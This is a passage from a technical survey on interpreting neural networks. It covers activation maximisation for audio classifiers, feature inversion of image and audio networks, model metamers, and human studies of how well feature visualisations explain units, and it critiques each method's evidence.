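They conclude that the network has not learned a single abstract pattern for each letter, which is plausible because English uses the same letter for many sounds. But a failed ascent is weak evidence for this, since the ascent can fail even when such a pattern exists. They decided against a stronger prior because it would favour results that resemble the data over insight into the model.

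Instead, they averaged real spectrograms. For each letter, they collected the stretches of speech that the network labelled with it, aligned them at the moment that mattered most for the prediction, and averaged them. They then subtracted the average over all letters. The result shows what is typical of speech that receives that label, although the network may not use all of it. Krug and Stober later proposed another method in *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020), for much the same reason, which is that speech is harder to interpret than images.

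### Changing the waveform itself

Changing the waveform instead of the spectrogram avoids results that no sound could produce, and makes phase estimation unnecessary. Herrmann's *Immersions* (2019) presented this approach as both research and a musical instrument. The network takes in four seconds of audio as a scaleogram, a spectrogram with a logarithmic frequency axis. A convolutional layer with fixed weights computes the scaleogram, using two filters for each frequency band and summing their squared outputs to get the energy in that band. Backpropagation can pass through this layer, so the gradient reaches the individual audio samples.

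The network learned without labels to predict its own later activations from earlier ones. *Immersions* describes one version trained on about 40 hours of house music and another trained on 200 hours of classical piano, and uses a piano version for the published sounds. A simple classifier using this version's features identified the composers of piano pieces with 77% accuracy, so the features contain musical information.

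Several constraints keep the result from depending on tiny details. Between steps, the program shifts the clip in time, changes its pitch slightly and hides random regions of the scaleogram. It also adds noise to the gradients and removes noise from the clip. The pitch changes are simple shifts along the scaleogram's logarithmic frequency axis. Extra terms in the objective can penalise noise or the total activity of the network. The activity penalty discourages sounds that excite every unit at once, from which a listener could learn little about the chosen unit.

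Herrmann can start from silence, noise or a drum loop and choose the target units during a performance. Each four-second clip, two bars of 4/4 at 120 beats per minute, plays in a loop while the program computes the next, so the sound changes gradually. The project includes no listening test and no measurements of the activations the finished clips produce, so it demonstrates a technique more than it shows what any unit detects. A clip that started from a drum loop also keeps the loop's rhythm, so that rhythm isn't evidence of what the unit detects.

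In *Deep Dream for Sound Synthesis*, Bisig and Wegner adapted DeepDream to two small networks that classify one second of raw audio, sampled at 44,100 Hz, instead of a spectrogram. One network has four convolutional layers and the other has eight. They trained each network separately on 200 kinds of sound event, 255 classes of instrument sounds and 218 Mandarin speakers.

In each round, the program smooths the gradient, changes the waveform by gradient ascent, shifts it by a random amount and removes high frequencies with a low-pass filter. For the main experiment, Bisig and Wegner started from white noise and ran 2,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.01 and a filter cut-off of 12,000 Hz. They maximised the activation of each feature map in every layer in turn, then measured the loudness, brightness, noisiness and roughness of the results.

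They found the low-pass filter crucial for reducing noise in the sounds from deep layers. Images pose a similar problem, since unconstrained ascent favours fine patterns. But the filter also hides any response a unit has to hiss above 12,000 Hz, and it limits comparisons of brightness between layers to the frequencies it lets through.

Bisig and Wegner also mention a project by Galac and Delgadino, who built audio filters into the objective for a ready-made network, YAMNet. Galac and Delgadino preferred the sounds they got with a sharp cut-off to those from ordinary DeepDream. They judged the sounds by musical interest, which suits a composer but doesn't indicate how faithfully the sounds represent the network.

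### Speech transformers

The blog post *Rough experiments in feature audiation* (2021) applies the method to Wav2Vec2, a Facebook speech network trained on 53,000 hours of unlabelled recordings. The network has a few convolutional layers followed by a 12-layer transformer, and it turns each 20 milliseconds of audio into 768 numbers. The transformer lets each number depend on the whole clip, so the objective rewards one unit's activation at one moment, penalises activation of its neighbours and favours silence at all other times.

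The search adjusts the sound's Fourier coefficients instead of its samples, and divides each coefficient by its frequency, so a component at 100 Hz starts out ten times as strong as one at 1,000 Hz. Small time shifts and added noise make the result more robust. According to the post, this worked better than changing the waveform directly.

The sounds for units in the early transformer layers were faintly speech-like. Maximising a unit over the whole clip gave chaotic sounds with some repeated features. The frequency scaling may explain part of the resemblance to speech, because speech also has most of its energy at low frequencies. Running the same procedure on a Wav2Vec2 with random weights would show how much of it remains without training.

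Two studies use real recordings to describe the neurons of audio transformers. *AND* (2024) collects the clips that excite each neuron most and describes them in words. In a transformer called AST, the clips for the 22,612 neurons with "loud" in their descriptions typically had larger amplitudes than those for the 32,734 neurons without it. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) identifies neurons that are active when a particular speech sound is present, and compares these groups of neurons across speakers' genders and pitch ranges.

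One could test such descriptions with activation maximisation. If a neuron's top clips are all high-pitched, one could start the ascent from a low-pitched sound and check whether the pitch rises. If only the loudness rises, the neuron may be detecting something else that accompanies high pitch in those clips.

### Speech commands with a decoder and a vocoder

In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues compared ascent with and without a learned prior. Their convolutional classifier, trained on mel spectrograms of 35 spoken commands such as "left" and "off", reached 82.75% test accuracy. For the prior, they trained an autoencoder on the same recordings. Its decoder turns a short code into a spectrogram, so the ascent can change the code instead of the spectrogram's individual cells.

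A WaveNet vocoder, trained on a different collection of speech recordings, then turned the results into sound. The researchers computed their spectrograms with the vocoder's own code, so the formats matched.

The optimisation started from 10,000 random inputs or codes per command and maximised that command's score. The resulting sounds were also given to a second classifier with the same design and training, to check whether the results were specific to one network.

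| | Ascent on the spectrogram | Ascent on the decoder's code |
|---|---|---|
| The original classifier recognises the command | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| The second classifier recognises the command | 7.6% | 67.5% |

Without the decoder, almost all the synthesised inputs worked only on the network they were made for. The 7.6% is only slightly better than the 2.9% expected from random guessing among 35 commands. The decoder's 67.5% isn't far below the original classifier's accuracy on real speech. But two networks with the same design and data probably share some weaknesses, so a second classifier of a different design would be a harder test. Success rates also varied between commands, from about 12% to 92%. The second classifier often misclassified "up", "tree" and "go".

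Soomro and colleagues also paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate the sounds from 1 ("bad", with completely unclear speech) to 5 ("excellent"). Five people rated each recording. The paper mentions 650 recordings and 3,150 ratings, which don't match. Its description of the samples adds up to 18 per command, or 630 recordings, which would give that number of ratings.

For sounds synthesised from noise, 23 of the 35 commands had an average rating above 1.5 with the decoder, compared with only one without it. The difference is clear, but 1.5 is a low threshold, because a rating of 2 still means "poor". The vocoder limited the ratings to about 4.

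When the ascent started from real recordings of the commands, the order reversed, with average ratings of 3.58 without the decoder and 2.97 with it. Passing speech through the autoencoder blurs it, while plain ascent changes scattered cells and leaves the original speech largely audible. A high rating in this test therefore mostly indicates that the original recording can still be heard.

The listeners saw the intended command while they rated its clarity. Knowing that a sound is supposed to be "seven" makes it easier to hear "seven" in it. Asking the listeners to write down the word they heard would have tested whether the sounds convey the command.

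The vocoder alone cannot explain why the decoder's sounds were more speech-like, since it also rendered the sounds made without the decoder. The decoder itself might explain it, because even a random code may produce something like speech. Ratings of sounds decoded from random codes before the ascent would show what the ascent added, but Soomro and colleagues don't report them.

They also used the method to investigate errors, moving the codes of test recordings towards the correct command and plotting them before and after. Codes for the same command moved in the same direction whoever was speaking, which they take as a strong indication that differences between speakers had caused many of the errors. But the ascent moves every code towards its command by design, so the movement doesn't show what caused the original errors.

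### Searching the input of a GAN

Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, studied a network that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts of music. The network was trained on French pop songs and takes log-mel spectrograms of 115 frames by 80 bands as input. Their replication of the network had an error rate of 8.4%.

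The prior is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into spectrograms and a second network learns to distinguish these from real ones. The generator is trained to make the second network misclassify its output, which makes its spectrograms more realistic. This training doesn't involve the singing detector, so one can use the same generator for any unit, or for another classifier with the same input format. By contrast, the image generator that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 was trained to invert one layer of a particular network.

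The search looks for the list of 128 numbers z that maximises

a(G(z)) + λ · log p(z)

G is the generator, a is the response of the chosen unit, and p(z) is the probability density of z under the normal distribution used in training. Apart from a constant, log p(z) is −‖z‖²/2, so the second term pulls z towards zero. The researchers use p(z) in place of the probability of the spectrogram, which they cannot compute.

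They chose the settings automatically. For each of 27 combinations of learning rate, λ and number of steps, they generated 50 spectrograms and recorded the unit's responses. They compared these with the responses to the 50 real excerpts that excited the unit most:

D = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

For example, if the real responses have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, D is 1 + 4 = 5. Unrealistic inputs often cause excessive responses, which increase the first term, and too little variety in the generated set increases the second. The researchers call D a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure for generated images, but D compares only one number per example.

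| Setting | Learning rate | λ | Steps | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.654 | Small, realistic changes |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 500 | 35.880 | Slightly unrealistic, with more harmonic and high-frequency energy |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,557.733 | Very sparse, with energies ten times those of real spectrograms |

The best and worst settings have the same λ, so the penalty cannot explain the difference between them. It is also very weak. A typical z has ‖z‖² of about 128, so with λ = 0.001 the penalty is about 0.06, while the ascent raises the response by several units. The learning rate and the number of steps matter more. Adam can move each component of z by roughly 1 in the best setting, 5 in the median and 100 in the worst. During training, almost all the components the generator received were between −3 and 3. The worst setting can therefore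 move z outside the region where the generator has learned to produce music, while the best one mostly keeps z near its random starting point.

D ranks these three settings sensibly, but a set of noise patterns would get a perfect score if their responses matched those of real excerpts. Stopping plain ascent at the right activation could produce such a set. D can therefore reject some bad settings for a given generator, but a low value is not evidence that the sounds are realistic.

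Mishra and colleagues used the best setting to maximise and minimise the output unit's response from the same four starting points. The values are responses before the sigmoid function converts them to probabilities.

| | Start 1 | Start 2 | Start 3 | Start 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ascent | −0.50 | −0.94 | 1.55 | −3.47 |
| After maximising | 5.83 | 5.52 | 6.10 | 2.96 |
| After minimising | −6.23 | −7.21 | −6.45 | −6.36 |

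A response of 5.83 means a 99.7% probability of singing, and −6.23 means 0.2%. The maximised spectrograms had stronger harmonics, few drum hits and little energy below the range of the voice. The minimised ones had more drums and bass. Initial listening tests were consistent with these differences, but the researchers left a larger test for future work.

A strength of the study is that each pair uses the same generator and starting music for both directions, so the differences between the two results depend on the detector. The missing bass suggests that the detector may treat bass as evidence against singing, since removing bass doesn't add a voice. One could test this by filtering the bass out of instrumental recordings and checking whether the detector detects singing more often.

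The prior also limits what the study can find. The generator learned from pop music, and unless it has learned to produce violin-like sounds, it can't reveal that a violin excites the singing detector.

| Study | Input to the network | What constrains the result | Route to sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Log-mel spectrogram | Nothing | Pictures only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two mel spectrograms | No stated prior | Griffin-Lim |
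| Krug and Stober | Normalised mel spectrogram | L1 and L2 penalties | Pictures only |
| Herrmann | Scaleogram computed from the waveform | Shifts, pitch changes, masking, noise and denoising | None needed |
| Bisig and Wegner | Waveform | Time shifts, smoothed gradients, low-pass filter | None needed |
| *Rough experiments in feature audiation* | Waveform | Frequency scaling, time shifts, noise | None needed |
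| Soomro and colleagues | Mel spectrogram | Decoder trained on the same speech | WaveNet vocoder |
| Mishra and colleagues | Log-mel spectrogram | GAN trained on pop music | Resynthesis by an unnamed method |

### One run from start to finish

The singing detector is a good example because Mishra and colleagues published nearly all their settings. They don't say how they turned the spectrograms into sound, so steps 8 to 10 are additions based on the problems described above.

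1. Choose the unit. Here it is the output unit, before the sigmoid. After the sigmoid, the ascent stopped almost at once, because the gradient nearly vanishes when the probability is close to 0 or 1.
2. Prepare the spectrograms. Sample the audio at 22,050 Hz, with frames of 1,024 samples that start 315 samples apart. Sum the magnitudes into 80 mel bands from 27.5 to 8,000 Hz, replace values below 10⁻⁷ with 10⁻⁷ and take the natural logarithm.
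3. Run the training songs through the detector in excerpts of 115 frames, starting a new excerpt every 50 frames. Keep the 50 highest responses for comparison.
4. Train the GAN on pop music in the same format. Mishra and colleagues used 600,000 rounds with 16 examples each and a learning rate of 0.0001. The generator produces 128 frames, which they trim to 115.
5. Draw 50 lists of 128 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Save the spectrogram that each one produces before the ascent.
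6. Run the ascent on each list with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.01, λ = 0.001 and 100 steps.
7. Compute D. For a new unit, try all 27 combinations: learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the same three values for λ, and 100, 500 or 1,000 steps. Then repeat the ascent in the opposite direction from the same starting points.
8. Undo the logarithm, estimate the full-frequency magnitudes from the 80 bands and use Griffin-Lim to find the phases. Use the same frame length and spacing as in step 2.
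9. Compute a new spectrogram from the finished sound, run it through the detector and compare the response with the one from step 6.
10. Listen to the starting, maximised and minimised versions in random order, without knowing which is which, and write down what differs before looking at the scores.

Trying all 27 combinations separately takes 720,000 gradient steps for the 50 lists. Saving the results at steps 100 and 500 of each 1,000-step run makes separate shorter runs unnecessary and reduces the total to 450,000.

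A fixed number of steps may be too many or too few for another unit. One could instead stop at a chosen activation, and the average of the 50 highest real responses would be a reasonable threshold. However, the first term of D would then be small by design, so it could no longer help to choose the settings.

### Recognising a bad result

Noise with a high score usually has a response far above that of any real excerpt. For the singing detector, responses reached 78 in the worst setting and about 6 in the best. A normal response doesn't rule out noise, since the ascent may have stopped early. Running the result through a separately trained classifier is a better check, and the speech-command study shows how large the difference can be.

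A trained vocoder may produce sound that seems like speech whatever the spectrogram contains. To check for this, one can give it a spectrogram of drums, or the synthesised spectrogram with its frames in random order. If these also sound like a voice, the voice heard in the original synthesised sound is not evidence about the unit.

A generator's limited range is harder to notice because its results sound good. One sign is that unrelated units produce similar sounds. To check whether the generator can produce a particular sound, such as a violin, one can search for the code that best reproduces a recording of it. If no code comes close, the ascent could not have found that sound either, so its absence from the results is not evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it. Plain ascent without the generator, using a low-pass filter, can also reveal preferences outside the generator's range, although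 the sound will be rougher.

The conversion to sound can also remove what excited the unit, which step 9 would reveal. For example, the unit's response might fall from 5.83 to 1, which lowers the probability of singing from 99.7% to 73%. To find the cause, one can convert a real excerpt with singing to a mel spectrogram and back in the same way. If the unit's response to the excerpt falls as much, the conversion is the cause. If the response hardly changes, the synthesised spectrogram probably contains patterns that no sound can produce.

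Soomro and colleagues tested their classifiers on the synthesised spectrograms, not on the audio that people heard. The responses that Mishra and colleagues report are also for spectrograms, so it is unknown how strongly the finished sounds would excite the networks in either study.

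## Reconstructing the input from a whole layer

Feature inversion reconstructs an input from all of a layer's activations, since an input synthesised to excite one unit provides little information about what the rest of the layer encodes.

Usually, many inputs produce the same activations. Suppose a layer has a single unit that adds two pixels. The inputs (3, 1), (2, 2), (4, 0) and (6, −2) all give 4. The activation determines the sum of the pixels but not their difference, so the difference in any reconstruction must come from the inversion method.

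### Optimising an input to match the activations

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and change the pixels by gradient descent. They minimise

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁A(x) + λ₂V(x)

Here Φ(σx) is the list of the layer's activations for the image x, Φ₀ is the list for the original photograph, and σ scales x to the usual size of a photograph. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² makes the mismatch comparable between layers. A(x) adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps any pixel from becoming extreme. V(x) is the total variation penalty:

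V(x) = Σ [(right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)²]^(β/2)

The sum runs over all pixels. With β = 1, the sharp edge 0, 0, 4, 4 and a gradual ramp from 0 to 4 both have a penalty of 4, so abrupt changes are not discouraged more than gradual ones. Reconstructions from layers that follow pooling then had isolated spikes at the positions the layer samples. With β = 2, which gives the sum of squared differences, the spikes disappeared, but real edges looked washed out. In the two-pixel example, this penalty would give (2, 2), the smoothest input with the right sum.

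Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 ImageNet photographs from their activations at each of 20 processing steps in a copy of AlexNet. They measured error as the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the photograph, as a percentage of the average distance between two photographs' activations. The table gives this error for some of the layers, before the ReLU, with three strengths of the total variation penalty.

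| Layer | λ₂ = 0.5 | λ₂ = 5 | λ₂ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolutional | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolutional | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| First fully connected | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| Logits | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

The logits have the lowest error, although their reconstructions look least like the photographs. The search has to match only 1,000 logits, compared with 290,400 activations in the first layer. The error therefore measures how well the search matched the layer's values, not how much of the photograph it recovered.

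Mahendran and Vedaldi used the weakest penalty for the lowest layers and the strongest for the highest, partly because the results looked better. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognisable photographs that grew fuzzier with depth, while those from the fully connected layers were arrangements of similar parts. For example, the deepest reconstructions of a flamingo photograph showed several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. With a much weaker penalty, the activations still matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural. Much of the deep reconstructions' resemblance to photographs therefore comes from the penalty.

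The same method can invert part of a layer. AlexNet's early layers contain two separate groups of channels. Reconstructions from one group showed mainly broad areas of colour, and those from the other mainly fine differences in brightness.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, the decoder, to turn a layer's activations back into the image. For an image x with activations φ, the decoder produces f(φ), and training minimises the average of

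‖x − f(φ)‖²

When several images share the same activations, the output with the lowest average squared error is the mean of those images. Suppose half the training inputs with a sum of 4 are (3, 1) and the other half are (1, 3). Outputting (2, 2) gives a squared error of 2 every time. Outputting (3, 1) gives 0 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 4. The decoder therefore learns to output (2, 2), which occurs nowhere in the training data. In a reconstructed photograph, this averaging blurs the details that the activations do not determine.

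Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder on ImageNet for each layer of AlexNet. The decoder for the logits has three fully connected layers followed by five layers that enlarge the image to 128 by 128 pixels. Training is slow, but each reconstruction then takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. A decoder also needs no gradient from the network under study.

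Reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the photographs but lost fine detail in deeper layers. The pixel error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Reconstructions from the logits were blurry but still had the right colours, with large objects in roughly the right places.

To find out whether the decoder was causing the blur, the researchers repeated the training and let AlexNet's weights change too. The last convolutional layer then gave almost perfect reconstructions, so the layer is large enough to hold the detail and this type of decoder can reproduce it. AlexNet lost the detail because it was trained to classify images rather than reconstruct them.

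They also altered the activations of the first fully connected layer before decoding them. Setting every non-zero activation to the same value hardly changed the reconstructions. Setting a random half of the activations to zero degraded the reconstructions more. Most of the recoverable information in this layer is therefore in which units are active, not in how strongly they respond.

### Detail that the method supplies

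Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the highest layers are sharper than those from Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder. But Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that the sharper reconstructions lose the original colours and positions, which their decoder recovers from essentially the same network.

Both results can be right. The decoder has learned only from photographs, so it needs only enough information to tell photographs apart. Suppose the left pixel in every training input is three times the right one. A decoder given the sum 4 would then return exactly (3, 1), although the sum alone does not determine the difference between the pixels. Gradient descent with a smoothness penalty can settle on images that no camera would produce, including some with the wrong colours. The logits may therefore be enough to identify the colours of a photograph but not those of an arbitrary image. The optimised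 images also matched the activations only approximately, and some of the colour information may lie in the remaining mismatch.

Dosovitskiy and Brox showed that a decoder can add colour. They trained decoders on three older kinds of image features, such as histograms of edge directions, computed from greyscale versions of the photographs. The decoders still produced colour images. Sky, sea, grass and trees were often the right colour, people sometimes stayed grey, and some objects were the wrong colour. The three decoders usually produced similar colours, but they had all learned from the same photographs, so this similarity doesn't show that the features contained any colour.

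Dosovitskiy and Brox gave the decoder activations that came from no image, drawing a random value for each unit from the range of values it normally takes. Random activations for the last convolutional layer produced images resembling abstract art, while those for the fully connected layers produced much more realistic pictures. A realistic reconstruction from a deep layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has preserved a scene, because the decoder can produce much of that realism from random numbers.

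Later decoders reduce the blur. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained the decoder as the generator of a GAN. This rewards sharp detail even where the activations don't determine it. For someone studying the layer, a blurry area is more informative, because it shows where the activations fit several images. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) instead learns a probability distribution over the inputs that fit. Several samples from it can show which details vary, without averaging them into a blur.

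### Inverting a singing detector

In their 2018 study of feature inversion, Mishra and colleagues applied decoders to sound. They inverted a singing detector of the same kind and input size as the one in the later GAN study. The detector has four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and two fully connected layers before its output.

The researchers trained one decoder for each of the eight layers, using about 100,000 excerpts from 61 pop songs. To reduce blurring, they added a second term to Dosovitskiy and Brox's loss. This term penalises differences between the activations that the original and the reconstruction produce in the detector's last convolutional layer. Decoders trained without it had similar or slightly lower errors, but the researchers considered the reconstructions made with it perceptually closer to the original. The term may also favour detail that the detector happens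 to respond to, so a decoder trained without it is a useful comparison.

They measured error as the distance between the original and reconstructed spectrograms, divided by the average distance between two excerpts. They credit this measure to Mahendran and Vedaldi, but the percentages in the table above are based on differences between activations, so the two sets of errors are not comparable. They tested on 1,280 excerpts from the same collection, taken from songs not used to train the detector or the decoders, and on 1,600 excerpts from another collection, RWC.

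| Layer | Numbers in the layer | What the reconstructions showed |
|---|---|---|
| First and second convolutional | 564,096 and 269,952 | Very close to the original |
| First max-pooling | 29,600 | Error rises sharply, but still similar to the original |
| Fourth convolutional | 44,352 | Harmonics and approximate timing, with some blur |
| First fully connected | 256 | Some harmonics and approximate starts of notes |
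| Second fully connected | 64 | No harmonics or timing, only high or low frequencies |

The input has 9,200 numbers and the fourth convolutional layer has almost five times as many, so having too few numbers cannot explain the blur in that layer's reconstruction. The reconstruction's error was about 18% lower than that from the first fully connected layer, which represents the same excerpt with 256 numbers.

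Errors were higher on RWC in all layers except the first two. The deeper features may suit the training songs better, but the decoders had also never trained on RWC, so they could have lost detail that the layers had kept. Training another set of decoders on RWC, with the detector unchanged, would separate the two explanations.

For a large number of excerpts, reconstructions from the last hidden layer had energy at high frequencies if the excerpt contained singing and at low frequencies if it didn't. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the layer has learned to separate the two classes. This is likely, since the output depends on this layer alone, but the reconstructions are weaker evidence of how the detector recognises singing. If the layer's 64 numbers mostly encode the class, a decoder that averages will return something like the average spectrogram of that class. The split between high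 and low frequencies could then reflect differences between the excerpts rather than the detector's method. Comparing the reconstructions with the average spectrogram of each class would show how much information they add to those averages.

The study examined the reconstructions as pictures and left listening to them for future work.

### Model metamers

In the study of human vision and hearing, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Durango and colleagues extended the idea to networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. They generated model metamers through feature inversion by optimisation, but without a prior.

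The lack of a prior matters because gradient descent changes the input only in ways the layer responds to. In the two-pixel example, suppose the search starts from the noise (5, −3), whose sum is 2. The gradient raises both pixels equally, so the search ends at (6, −2). The sum is now right, but the difference between the pixels is still 8, as it was in the noise.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested such inputs on people. They generated each metamer with 24,000 steps of gradient descent and kept it only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's better than chance on three measures. They determined the chance level from a million random pairs of natural inputs.

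| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in the main comparison | Ten object recognisers | Two word recognisers |
| Originals | 400 photographs | 400 two-second clips |
| Task | Choose one of 16 categories after seeing the image for 0.3 seconds | Type the word in the middle of the clip, out of 793 |
| Chance of guessing correctly | 6.25% | 0.13% |
| Participants | 22 for five networks, 21 for the other five | 20 |
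| Correct on unaltered originals in earlier laboratory tests | 89% | 86% |

People tested online recognised the unaltered originals about as accurately as people in the laboratory, or more accurately. People could recognise metamers from the early layers, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell with depth in all twelve networks. For the image networks, it was close to chance in the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Metamers from the later layers of the speech networks also sounded like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training on labels cannot be the only cause.

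Each network recognised its own metamers about as well as the originals. This follows from the procedure, because in a network where each layer receives input only from the one before, two inputs with identical activations in one layer have identical activations in every later layer. The only new information comes from the human responses, which show that the network treats some inputs as equivalent that people do not, so it is invariant to changes that matter to human recognition. They don't show that the network confuses ordinary photographs with one another. The two-pixel unit gives the same output for (6, −2) and (3, 1), but if no natural input contains a negative pixel, this confusion will never occur in practice.

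The distinction also explains how noise-like inputs can produce matching late activations even though a decoder can recover colours and positions from AlexNet's logits. The decoder is limited to images like those it was trained on, while the metamer search can use any input.

Feather and colleagues also tested the effect of a prior by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties when making metamers for AlexNet. People recognised these metamers more often than those made without the penalties, but still much less often than natural images. The activations also tended to match less well. A recognisable reconstruction can therefore make the network's invariances seem closer to ours than they are, because the penalties exclude many of the unrecognisable inputs that match the layer's activations.

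Changing the network's training helped more. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer to adversarial examples. It made metamers from image networks easier to recognise, but training with random changes of the same size did not. For speech, adversarial changes to the cochleagram, a spectrogram-like representation modelled on the ear, worked better than changes to the waveform. Another version of AlexNet smoothed its feature maps before shrinking them, to reduce the aliasing that Zeiler and Fergus had noticed. This greatly improved the metamers from its middle layers but not those from its last ones.

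Feather and colleagues then gave each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise those from the late layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Across 219 layers of image networks and 144 of audio networks, the metamers that people recognised best were generally also the ones that other networks recognised best. Many of the invariances therefore seem specific to a single network, since all the networks would share any invariances that the task imposed.

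The experiment cannot rule out that individual people have invariances no one else shares, because nobody can run gradient descent on a human brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design reduced the networks' idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system need not have as many. *MAME*, another metamer project, builds human feedback into the search.

The search also finds some of a layer's metamers more often than others. One unrecognisable metamer is enough to show that the layer can respond to such an input as it does to the original, but the share of unrecognisable metamers in an experiment depends partly on which ones the search tends to find. Comparisons between networks are therefore less certain than the finding that all of them have unrecognisable metamers.

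### Information that a layer keeps but the network does not use

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, a and b, and the next layer uses only a. A decoder can still recover whatever b represents, although b has no effect on the network's output. A good reconstruction therefore shows that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it.

Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, made green and blue versions, and reconstructed all three from the logits. The reconstructions reproduced the colours precisely. They then decoded the logits with all but the five largest set to zero, and again with only those five set to zero. The many small logits mattered more for the reconstruction than the five largest. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, so most of what the decoder uses does not affect the prediction. One reservation is that setting logits to zero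 produces combinations that were absent from the decoder's training data.

Testing whether the network uses colour requires changing the colour of the input and comparing the network's predictions, because the reconstructions alone cannot show it. The three apples also allow this test, and from the predictions Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that colour can be very important for classification.

In a separate paper, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) used feature inversion to look for the region of a spectrogram that most influences a singing detector's prediction, which comes closer to showing what information the detector uses. A direct test of whether the detector needs the note timing visible in reconstructions from its convolutional layers would be to blur the starts of the notes in a recording and run it through the network again. If the singing score stays the same, the network can do without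 their exact timing, even if the reconstruction shows it clearly.

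## Testing what a visualisation says about a unit

If a visualisation explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new inputs. For images, researchers have tested this by asking people to guess which of two photographs excites a unit more. Nobody appears to have asked listeners to predict a unit's responses from a synthesised sound, and the nearest evidence for sound comes from statistics on recorded clips.

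### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the images that Olah and colleagues' 2017 method synthesises for Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. A participant saw 18 reference images for a feature map, nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, along with two new photographs from ImageNet's validation set. One photograph had among the highest activations in the set and the other had among the lowest. The participant had to pick the one with the high activation.

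| References | Real photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong | 73% | about 65% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the synthetic images clearly help. But real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, did better in every comparison. In the first experiment, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

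The first experiment had ten participants and the second had 23. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Results also didn't differ significantly between random feature maps and ones hand-picked as easy to interpret, so selective publication of the best pictures seems to be a minor problem.

Real reference images may have an unfair advantage when participants judge real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit responds to real inputs. But if the nine strongest photographs all show dogs on grass, the correct choice probably does too, and a participant can pick it without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass.

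### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, removed this shortcut by showing two copies of a photograph that strongly excited the unit, each partly covered by a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. To do this reliably, they needed to know which part of the scene mattered.

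Supporters of synthetic images argue that optimisation separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. If so, synthetic images should do especially well here. The researchers tested 18 units of Inception V1 with five groups of 50 online participants, giving each group a different kind of reference. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic references, about as often with real photographs, and 60% of the time with no references.

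People do better than chance without references because some answers are easy to guess. Participants would have scored 63% by always picking the copy in which the main object remained visible, or by always picking the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast. The synthetic images added only eight points to the score without references. If participants always answered correctly when they learned what mattered from the images, and scored 60% on the other trials, an overall score of 68% would mean that they learned it in one trial in five.

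The references may not be the only reason for the low scores. One group saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most, which nearly reveals the answer, but did no better. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. A fixed square may cover only part of what activates a unit, and some units may respond to features that people can't recognise. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies' activations differed more, which suggests that some trials were hard because there was little difference to detect.

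### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

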